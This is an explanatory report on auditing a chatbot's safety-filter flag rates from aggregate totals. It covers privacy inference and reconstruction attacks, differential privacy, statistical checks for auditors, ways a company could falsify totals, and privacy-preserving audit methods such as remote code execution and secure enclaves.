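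Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, argue that an unwanted inference is a breach only if the person's own data caused it. To test this, they imagine that the publisher had replaced the person's record with an unrelated one, and ask whether outsiders could still have inferred as much. By this test the 20% is not a breach, but the increase to 88% is. Kifer's earlier deFinetti attack on Anatomy would also partly count as a breach, since some of its accuracy comes from knowing which values appear in the target's own group.

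A study that followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 established that smoking is linked to cancer. An insurer can use this result to charge a smoker born in the 1980s more, even though the study contains no data about that person. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) points out that a rule limiting how much any release may change people's beliefs about an individual would require publishers to suppress the finding that smoking causes cancer. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) accepts that such inferences can be harmful, but treats the harm as a policy matter, separate from the confidentiality of the data.

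The opposing view goes back to the statistician Tore Dalenius, who wrote in 1977 that a disclosure occurs if a published statistic lets someone determine a person's value more accurately than they could without it. Cormode defends this view by arguing that an attacker who is confident about someone's secret doesn't care whether that person took part in the study. Most attackers also couldn't have run a large genetic study themselves, but they can use its published results for free. *Inferential or Differential* (2012) also treats limiting inferences from other people's records as a separate privacy requirement.

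Cormode showed that such inferences can work even when the publisher adds noise to protect individuals. He built a classifier from noisy counts of how often each trait occurred with each occupation in the Adult data. It was far more accurate than always guessing the most common occupation, which is right 13% of the time, and it did about as well on people whose records he had left out of the counts. When he used it to predict marital status instead, its predictions for about a quarter of the people had more than 80% confidence. In some of his tests, about 85% of these predictions were correct. The noise hid each person's contribution but had little effect on patterns across 30,000 people. The classifier was less accurate than the deFinetti attack when the attack was used on very small groups, but more accurate when the attack was used on groups of seven.

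By Dalenius's definition, any successful audit of the chatbot is a disclosure, because publishing the medical flag rate improves everyone's guesses about medical users. The only way to avoid this is to give up the audit. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) describes a similar problem in European data protection guidance, which on a strict reading would prevent almost any useful release, and recommends an exception for population-level knowledge. The test by Kifer and colleagues is therefore the more practical rule for deciding what an audit may use, but it doesn't address Cormode's concern. Before publishing a flag rate for a category such as suicide or drug use, an auditor should ask what people could do with the rate if they knew that someone had asked such a question or received a flag.

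### Attacks that don't use a population pattern

Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025), in *DeSIA*, tested whether a limited number of published counts can reveal something about individuals even when there is no general pattern to learn. They used US census data from ten blocks, or small areas, with more than 4,540 residents each, whereas 99% of blocks have fewer than 454. From each block they took a tenth of the people as the secret dataset and gave the attacker the rest as background. They then replaced each person's answer to whether they were Hispanic with a separate coin flip. Since the new answers were unrelated to age, sex or race, the attacker could learn about them only from the published counts.

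The attacker knew the target's other traits and that nobody else in the secret dataset shared all of them. The publisher released only one count for every four people, for example the number of Hispanic women of a certain age. The attack first looks for a dataset that fits all the counts, then for another that also fits but gives a different answer for the target. If there is none, the first answer is certain. Otherwise, the attack simulates 20,000 datasets containing the target and uses their counts to train a classifier that estimates which answer is more likely.

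Researchers often score such attacks by AUC, which here is the chance that the attack ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it. Guessing scores 0.5. DeSIA scored 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier method. When its threshold was set to wrongly identify only 0.1% of people without the attribute, it correctly identified 14% of those with it. Among people whose attribute could not be deduced with certainty from the counts, it scored 0.67 and identified 6%.

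The risk is therefore very uneven, and the average can look low even when a few people are badly exposed. Desfontaines describes another attack, by Liu and colleagues, that looks for statements true of every dataset that fits the published statistics. It can single out some people with certainty even when many datasets fit.

Two totals for 1,000 conversations give far less information than the counts in these experiments. But a company that broke its flag totals down by language, country, hour and subscription type could easily publish 250 numbers for 1,000 conversations, the same ratio Mao and colleagues used. An attacker who knew those details about a user could try to infer whether the user had received a flag, without knowing anything about the prompt.

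### What differential privacy guarantees

Exact totals can expose a user in a batch of any size if the attacker knows enough about everyone else. Suppose a user's output is in a batch with 999 others, and an attacker knows that 49 of those others were flagged. A published total of 50 would tell the attacker that the user's output was flagged too.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding noise to the totals. It requires that for any two datasets that differ in one record, and for any possible set of results,

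P(result from the first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result from the second dataset).

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. Changing one record can raise the probability of a result by at most 11% at ε = 0.1, but can multiply it by up to 2.7 at ε = 1.

Changing one of the chatbot's records can change the medical and flag totals by one each. To guarantee ε for both totals together, the company can add Laplace noise with a scale of 2/ε to each. The noise makes estimates less precise, as the previous section showed, but it limits what anyone can learn from a user's own record, however small the batch. In the two-conversation batch, someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the medical user had received a flag could raise that estimate to at most about 40% at ε = 1. With the exact totals, the estimate would rise to 88%.

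The guarantee does not cover the step from 5% to 20%, because differential privacy ensures only that taking part makes almost no difference to the results. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) gives the example of Rick, a smoker who takes part in a medical study. Withdrawing wouldn't have protected him from the finding that smoking causes cancer, because the study would have reached it without him.

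It also doesn't necessarily hide facts that appear in other people's records. If five colleagues ask the chatbot about the same accident at work, removing one person's conversation still leaves four that describe the accident. *Inferential or Differential* cites Kifer and Machanavajjhala, who showed that hiding all evidence of a person's participation requires assumptions about how records are related.

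### Protecting a record or a user

The definition depends on what counts as one record. Kifer and colleagues assume for convenience that each person has exactly one, which is reasonable for a census but not for a chatbot. A company might treat each message as a record and guarantee ε = 1 for each. A user with 26 messages in a batch, about the weekly average for ChatGPT users in July 2025, could then change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e²⁶, or about 200 billion, which makes the formal guarantee practically useless for that user.

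Experiments with location data suggest that the difference also matters in practice. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that tries to tell whether a person was among 1,000 people whose visits were counted by place and hour. With exact counts, the attack had an AUC of 0.99. With noise that guaranteed ε = 1 for each visit, its AUC was still above 0.9. On a dataset of phone records with the same noise, the AUC was 0.84 even when the attacker knew only a random tenth of the target's visits. The noise hid any single visit well, but not the combined effect of a person's many visits on the counts.

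Guan and colleagues conclude that the only effective protection is a strong guarantee covering everything a person does in a day or in the whole dataset. For a chatbot, either guarantee requires a limit on how much one user can contribute. If the company counted at most ten messages from each user per day, one user could change each daily total by up to ten. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each user and day would then require noise with a scale of 20. This noise would overwhelm the chance variation in batches of 1,000 but hardly matter in batches of a million.

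Protecting a user over a whole year takes much more noise, because the privacy losses from 365 daily releases add up. If the losses are simply summed, keeping the yearly total at ε = 1 requires raising the scale of the noise to 7,300. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 10,000, compared with 300 for the chance variation in the medical total at a million messages a day. More refined accounting of the losses can reduce the noise needed. A company that says its daily totals satisfy differential privacy should specify whether the guarantee covers a message, a user's day or a user's entire history.

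## What should an auditor check, and what else could they ask for?

A faulty series of totals can still give a plausible flag rate, so an auditor should check the data before estimating anything. A sensible order is:

1. Confirm that the prompt and output totals cover the same records.
2. Calculate the bounds.
3. Test whether the records behave like independent draws from a fixed distribution.
4. Estimate the flag rate with a method that suits the test results.
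5. Report how the answer changes under weaker assumptions.

### Do both totals cover the same records?

The company should explain how it sampled and labeled the conversations, which users it left out, and whether it rounded the totals, added noise or withheld any days. It should also publish the number of records behind each total. Equal counts for prompts and outputs wouldn't show that both totals came from the same conversations, because two separate samples of 1,000 conversations would also have equal counts.

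An attribute that prompts and outputs share gives a better check. Suppose 20% of the invented chatbot's conversations are in Spanish, and it always answers in the language of the prompt. If the company counts Spanish prompts and Spanish outputs from the same conversations, the two counts should match every day. With separate samples of 1,000, they would typically differ by about 18, and with samples that share half their records, by about 13. The attribute has to occur often, because counts of a rare one could expose individual pairs, as in the earlier Icelandic example.

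The auditor can then calculate the bounds, which require no assumption about which prompts produced which outputs. For the chatbot, the medical flag rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. If the only question is whether the rate exceeds 60%, the audit can stop there.

### Three tests of the assumptions

If records are independent and 10% of prompts are medical, the number of medical prompts in batches of 1,000 should have a variance of 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 90. With the drift from the earlier example, where the medical share has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the variance is 115, or 1.28 times the variance under independence. In batches of a million, the ratio is 279. At the 5% significance level, an auditor with a year of daily totals would detect the excess variance in batches of 1,000 about 95% of the time, but with 50 days of totals, only a little over a third of the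 time.

The auditor should run the same test on the flag total, where changes in the filter are more likely to show up. A variance that is too small is also a warning sign. For example, if the company withheld the totals for all days with fewer than 45 flags, the variance of the remaining flag totals would be more than 40% below the expected value.

An auditor can't tell from the variance whether drift does any harm. In batches of a million, the ratio for medical prompts is 279 when flag rates stay fixed and a fitted line is accurate. It is also 279 when flag rates change with the mix, which can give the line the wrong sign.

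The auditor can also test whether the batches are independent, as they should be, by checking whether the number of medical prompts on one day predicts the number of flags on the next. If the batches are independent, the correlation over 365 days will usually fall between −0.10 and 0.10. If the mix drifts so slowly that consecutive days are nearly alike, the expected correlation is 0.97 in batches of a million, but only 0.06 in batches of 1,000, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The auditor should also compare days a week apart to catch weekend patterns.

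Finally, estimates from small batches should agree with estimates from the same batches merged. Suppose the chatbot has a million conversations a day, and its mix changes from day to day but not within a day. If flag rates are fixed, lines fitted to hourly and daily totals both have a slope of 0.167. In the earlier misleading series, where the rate for other prompts falls as the medical share rises, the slopes are 0.001 and −0.013. Both are wrong, but a year of data would be enough to detect the difference between them. Merging batches can therefore reveal harmful drift that the variance test can't distinguish from harmless drift.

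Merging the days into weeks would not have helped, because the slope would stay at −0.013 if each day's mix were independent of the last. The test is also weak in small batches. With 1,000 conversations a day, the hourly and daily slopes would be 0.165 and 0.128, only about one standard error apart.

Each test misses some faults:

| Fault | Variance | Next day's flags | Merged batches |
|---|---|---|---|
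| Mix changes independently each day | Detects | Misses | Detects harmful drift only if batches are shorter than a day |
| Mix changes slowly | Detects | Detects in large batches | Detects harmful drift |
| Users send several related messages | Detects | Detects only if users return | Detects only if merging joins messages from the same users |
| Company withholds days with few flags | Detects | Misses | Misses |
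| Company samples prompts and outputs separately | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Labeling errors in prompts and outputs are linked | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The language check can catch separate sampling. To find linked labeling errors, people have to read some of the conversations.

### Reporting how much depends on the assumptions

If the tests find nothing unusual, the auditor can use the covariance method or maximum likelihood. If only the variance is too large, a fitted line is safer. But flag rates might have changed with the mix without any test detecting it, so the auditor should show how much such a change would affect the results.

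Suppose a year of totals with this drift gives a slope of 0.167. The auditor might allow the flag rate for other prompts to rise or fall by up to 0.2 percentage points for each point of medical share. The possible medical flag rates, including 95% margins for chance where they apply, would then be:

| Assumption | 1,000 conversations a day | A million a day |
|---|---|---|
| The totals are correct | 0 to 50% | 0 to 50% |
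| Flag rates are also unrelated to the mix | 14% to 26% | 19.6% to 20.4% |
| The rate for other prompts may change by up to 0.2 points per point of medical share | 11% to 29% | 3% to 37% |

The larger chatbot's interval in the middle row is less than a point wide. But nearly all the variation in its mix comes from drift, so a slightly weaker assumption widens the interval to 34 points. An auditor who reported only the middle row would make the result look far more certain than it is.

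### Fixing the plan in advance

Auditors choose which categories to test, which days to exclude and when to stop, and they may be tempted to do so after seeing which choices give a striking result. In *AuditLock*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) try to prevent this in audits of synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate a confidential file. Before anyone opens the protected audit sample, the data's custodian fixes the intended use, the candidate datasets, the analyses, a tolerance for each analysis and the schedule. The custodian also includes a deliberately bad dataset as a negative control, and the other results count only if the audit rejects it.

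A chatbot auditor could set the dates, categories, classifier versions, rules for excluding days, test thresholds and estimation method in advance, along with the flag rate that would lead to an objection. Comparing each day's prompts with the next day's flags can serve as the negative control. Prompts and flags from different days can't come from the same exchange, so the method should find no association between them.

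A control is informative only if the audit has enough data to show a failure. Opoku and Banahene re-examined five of their audits of public datasets and found that none had clearly shown the bad dataset to be outside the tolerance. In two cases, the audit had rejected the dataset only because the margin of error was wide. The next-day comparison has a similar weakness with 1,000 conversations a day, because it would usually miss slow drift.

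They also calculate beforehand whether an ideal dataset could pass. Suppose the chatbot's auditor will approve it only if the 95% interval for the medical flag rate lies entirely below 10%. After a year of daily totals, a chatbot with a 5% flag rate in every category would pass only about 31% of the time. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 1,800 days of totals.

The plan also has to allow for the number of comparisons, so an auditor who tests many prompt categories needs wider intervals. In a simulation by Opoku and Banahene, intervals designed for a single comparison contained the true value 99.5% of the time. With 100 independent comparisons, they contained all the true values only 49% of the time.

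Dependent records can cause even larger errors. In another simulation, Opoku and Banahene used 50 blocks of 200 identical rows. When they treated the 10,000 rows as independent, their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 10% of the time. Coverage rose to 99.65% when they used the 50 block averages instead. For a chatbot, the plan might use the blocks of consecutive days suggested earlier.

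A plan can still contain arbitrary choices. Opoku and Banahene rounded their tolerances up to the next multiple of 0.005, and in their second round of tests no candidate would have passed without this rounding. They also recorded a hash of each plan, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, in a ledger. But they kept the ledger themselves and submitted it to a public timestamping service only after the audits, so outsiders cannot independently verify the order of events. An auditor can avoid this by depositing the plan with a third party before the first batch appears.

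### What a dishonest company could hide

Suppose the chatbot's company publishes the year's medical totals in the right order but shuffles the flag totals among the days. Both lists keep their means and variances, medical totals don't predict the next day's flags, and estimates from merged batches agree with those from small ones. But the shuffle removes the association between medical prompts and flags on the same day, so the auditor estimates a medical flag rate of about 5% instead of 20%.

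The company could also invent the totals by simulating a chatbot that flags every category at 5%. These totals would have exactly the same distribution as honest totals from such a chatbot, so no test of them could distinguish the two. This is the same reason no decision rule could separate the earlier safe and harmful worlds.

Much smaller changes would be enough. The company could subtract a sixth of a flag from the day's total for every medical prompt above 100 and add a sixth for every prompt short of 100. This changes the daily flag total by 1.3 on average and reduces the covariance to zero. The variance of the flag total falls by about 5%, which would look like chance in a year of data.

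Choosing which days to publish is easier to detect. The company could remove the association between the two totals by leaving out the 33 or so days, out of 365, that contribute most to the covariance. But this would make the variances of both totals about a fifth too small, and readers could see the missing dates unless the company presented the remaining days as a sample.

A company has less room to alter counts if it must commit to its records before it knows which ones an auditor will inspect. It could publish a hash of each day's matched labels along with the totals. The auditor would later choose a few days at random and compare the records for those days with the published figures. To hide the association through small whole-number changes to the flag counts, the company would have to alter the totals on about four days in five, so checking three days would expose it about 99% of the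 time. The auditor would need access to those days' records, and would still have to trust that the company hadn't falsified the logs before computing the hashes.

### What better data would cost

Separate totals give so little information that an auditor might prefer to ask for a small amount of better data. For a chatbot with 1,000 conversations a day and stable flag rates, the options compare as follows:

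| Data | Standard error of medical flag rate, in percentage points | What the company has to do | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of separate daily totals | 3.5 | Publish counts | Both totals cover the same records |
| 1,000 matched medical prompts | 1.3 | Let someone examine sensitive conversations | The sample is random |
| A year of daily joint tables, noise scale 1 | 0.2 | Count pairs and add noise | The counts are honest |
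| The same tables, noise scale 20 | 1.2 | Also limit each user's contribution | The counts are honest |
| Two specially composed batches of 1,000 | 2.0 | Sort prompts by category | The batches have the stated mix |
| A year of matched records with randomized labels | 1.6 | Randomize and release each record | The original labels are genuine |
| Approved code run on a year of matched records | 0.2 | Review the code and prepare the log | The log is genuine and complete |

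### A small matched sample

An auditor would need about 2,800 daily batches of totals, or nearly eight years' worth, to get the same precision as from 1,000 medical prompts paired with their outputs. People could also check the labels in the paired sample. But someone would have to examine sensitive conversations, and if the company selected them in a biased way, the result would be biased too. If the company can't sample by category, it would have to draw about 10,000 random conversations to find 1,000 medical prompts.

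The published totals can make the estimate from those 10,000 conversations more precise. If the auditor knows p and q exactly and estimates r by maximum likelihood, the standard error falls from 1.3 to 1.0 percentage points, about as much as it would with 55% more matched conversations.

*Extension of Coupling via the Projection of Optimal Transport* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) proposes a more general way to combine the two kinds of data. The method finds the joint distribution that has the large dataset's marginal totals and is as close as possible to the small matched sample. It measures closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far.

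Suppose a sample of 200 matched conversations has 16 medical prompts, four of which led to flagged outputs, and 184 other prompts, four of which also did. The medical flag rate in the sample is 25%. But 8% of the sample's prompts are medical and 4% of its outputs are flagged, while the known totals are 10% and 5%. To match those totals, one version of the method moves 2/92 of the probability on other prompts to medical prompts and, independently, 1/96 of the probability on unflagged outputs to flagged ones. This raises the medical-and-flagged share from 2% to 2.13% and lowers the medical flag rate to 21.3%. That is closer to the true rate of 20%, but with another sample the adjustment could move the estimate further away.

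Kim and colleagues tested the approach with 1,000 matched records and a million unmatched ones. The typical error in estimating a probability of 60% fell from 1.9 percentage points to 1.2. They also estimated how many people in Illinois lacked health insurance, using about 613,000 matched census records and totals for the whole population. For one group, adding the totals improved the estimate as much as having 1.41 times as many matched records would have. But for two of the eight groups they reported, the recommended interval was no narrower than the one from matched records alone.

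The size of the matched sample still limits precision, because the error shrinks roughly with the square root of that size, however many totals are available. The ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, made the estimates look too certain. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 88% to 90% of simulations, so Kim and colleagues recommend a version that draws smaller subsamples. An auditor using their method would also have to decide how far apart medicine and programming are, which has no obvious answer.

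### Joint tables with noise

A company that counts the pairs can publish all four inner cells with Laplace noise instead of exact separate totals. At scale 1, the typical error in each cell is 1.4 records, so the day's count of 20 flagged medical prompts might appear as 19 or 21. The noise adds little to ordinary chance variation. After a year, the standard error of the medical flag rate is 0.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 from exact separate totals.

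Opoku and Banahene also found that moderate noise did little harm when they built synthetic data from two-way tables of a California census survey. A model trained on the synthetic data had a prediction error 0.0126 to 0.0131 higher than that of a model trained on real data, whether or not the tables contained noise.

Noise at scale 1 protects only a single record, with ε = 2. The scale of 20 calculated earlier, which protects up to ten messages per user each day, gives a typical error of 28 records per cell. One day's table would be almost useless at that scale, but a year of tables would give a standard error of 1.2 points. These noisier tables would still be more informative than exact separate totals, which have no such privacy guarantee.

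To protect a user's whole year of messages, the company could publish a single annual table with noise at scale 7,300. This would ruin the estimate at 1,000 messages a day but add an error of only about 0.02 points at a million a day. The auditor would still have to trust the company's counts, because adding noise doesn't make them harder to falsify.

### Batches that the auditor designs

An auditor could ask the company to assemble one batch of 500 medical and 500 other prompts, and another of 1,000 other prompts. The expected numbers of flags are 117 and 33. The two totals would give the medical flag rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points, smaller than that from a year of ordinary daily totals. A batch of only medical prompts would give the rate directly, but a company willing to publish that total would have little reason to withhold the joint table.

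The auditor could also ask the company to divide each day's 1,000 conversations at random into ten groups of 100 and report totals for each group. Comparing groups from the same day would remove the effect of drift between days, and a year of these totals would give a standard error of about 1.2 points. Smaller groups would give more precise estimates but make it easier to guess individual prompt-output pairs.

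Auditors can also write the prompts themselves and ask the company only for the number of flags. They then know the mix exactly, but their medical prompts may differ from those of real users. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) prove in *P2NIA* that the resulting error can be as large as the difference between the two distributions. They trained a model on Californian data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then used data from other states to measure the gap between its predictions for men and women. The true gap was 0.01, but the average error was about 0.13. Data from six of the states would have led an auditor to the wrong conclusion about the model's fairness.

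### Computing on matched records without releasing them

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the company supply privacy-protected records based on its own users:

1. The auditor specifies the number of records and the group to study.
2. The company runs its model on some of its own data.
3. It either chooses a way to randomize the records or trains a program to generate synthetic ones.
4. It produces the requested number of protected records.
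5. It sends them to the auditor.
6. The auditor calculates the fairness measure.

In the randomized version, the company keeps each value with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1), where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise replaces it. For a yes-or-no label with ε = 1, it keeps the true answer 73% of the time. If the chatbot's company randomized the category and the flag this way, a year of records would give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points after the auditor corrected for the randomization. An auditor who asks for the synthetic version needs to specify that it must preserve the relationship under study. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues preserve the tables linking group, true outcome and prediction, because a generator that matched only the totals could lose those links.

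The auditor can also write code for the company to run on its own data. *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains how to do this with PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined. The company loads its user log onto a server and gives the auditor a mock version with the same columns but invented values. The auditor writes code that works on the mock data, and the company reviews the code, runs it on the real log and returns only the result. For the chatbot, the code would count four kinds of record.

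This requires little special equipment, but in the simplest version the auditor must trust that the company hasn't faked or swapped the log. In OpenMined's tutorial, the owner runs the code and deposits the answer, so a dishonest owner could deposit a different answer. More elaborate versions add checks on the data and results.

Researchers have used this approach on real user data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes pilots with Dailymotion, Twitter and LinkedIn under the Christchurch Call, an initiative against extremist content online. According to the UK government's case study *OpenMined*, four outside researchers queried logs of how users interacted with recommendations on Dailymotion and LinkedIn. OpenDP, a privacy software project, puts LinkedIn's dataset at about 70 million rows. The pilots involved recommendation systems rather than chatbots, but the researchers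 also needed to study linked records without receiving them.

Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers came closer to a chatbot audit, although the researchers submitted questions for Claude to answer rather than submitting their own code. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier pilot that tested a way to protect both sides' data. OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to run an evaluation inside a secure enclave, which is hardware that keeps data confidential while processing it and can prove which software it is running. Anthropic and the institute both reviewed and approved the code before either side's material entered the enclave.

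The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential test. It took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. The participants spent most of that time agreeing on what to run, while transferring the material and running the computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Trask and colleagues did not test the method on user logs or at the scale of a real evaluation.

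Participants must trust the hardware and its verification service, which Microsoft and NVIDIA provided in the pilot. The enclave can prove that it ran the approved code, but not that the company loaded a complete and genuine log. Work on such systems continues. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on privacy-preserving evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. ExecutiveGov dates the partnership to March 2026.

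Returning only results doesn't protect users if an auditor can ask unlimited questions. In experiments with 200 to 800 records, Opoku and Banahene recovered every hidden yes-or-no label by asking for exact averages over different combinations of records. They needed about 0.6 questions per record, so roughly 600 questions could expose every flag in a log of 1,000 conversations. Coarse rounding or enough random noise prevented nearly all complete recoveries. Opoku and Banahene recommend that custodians count and limit questions.
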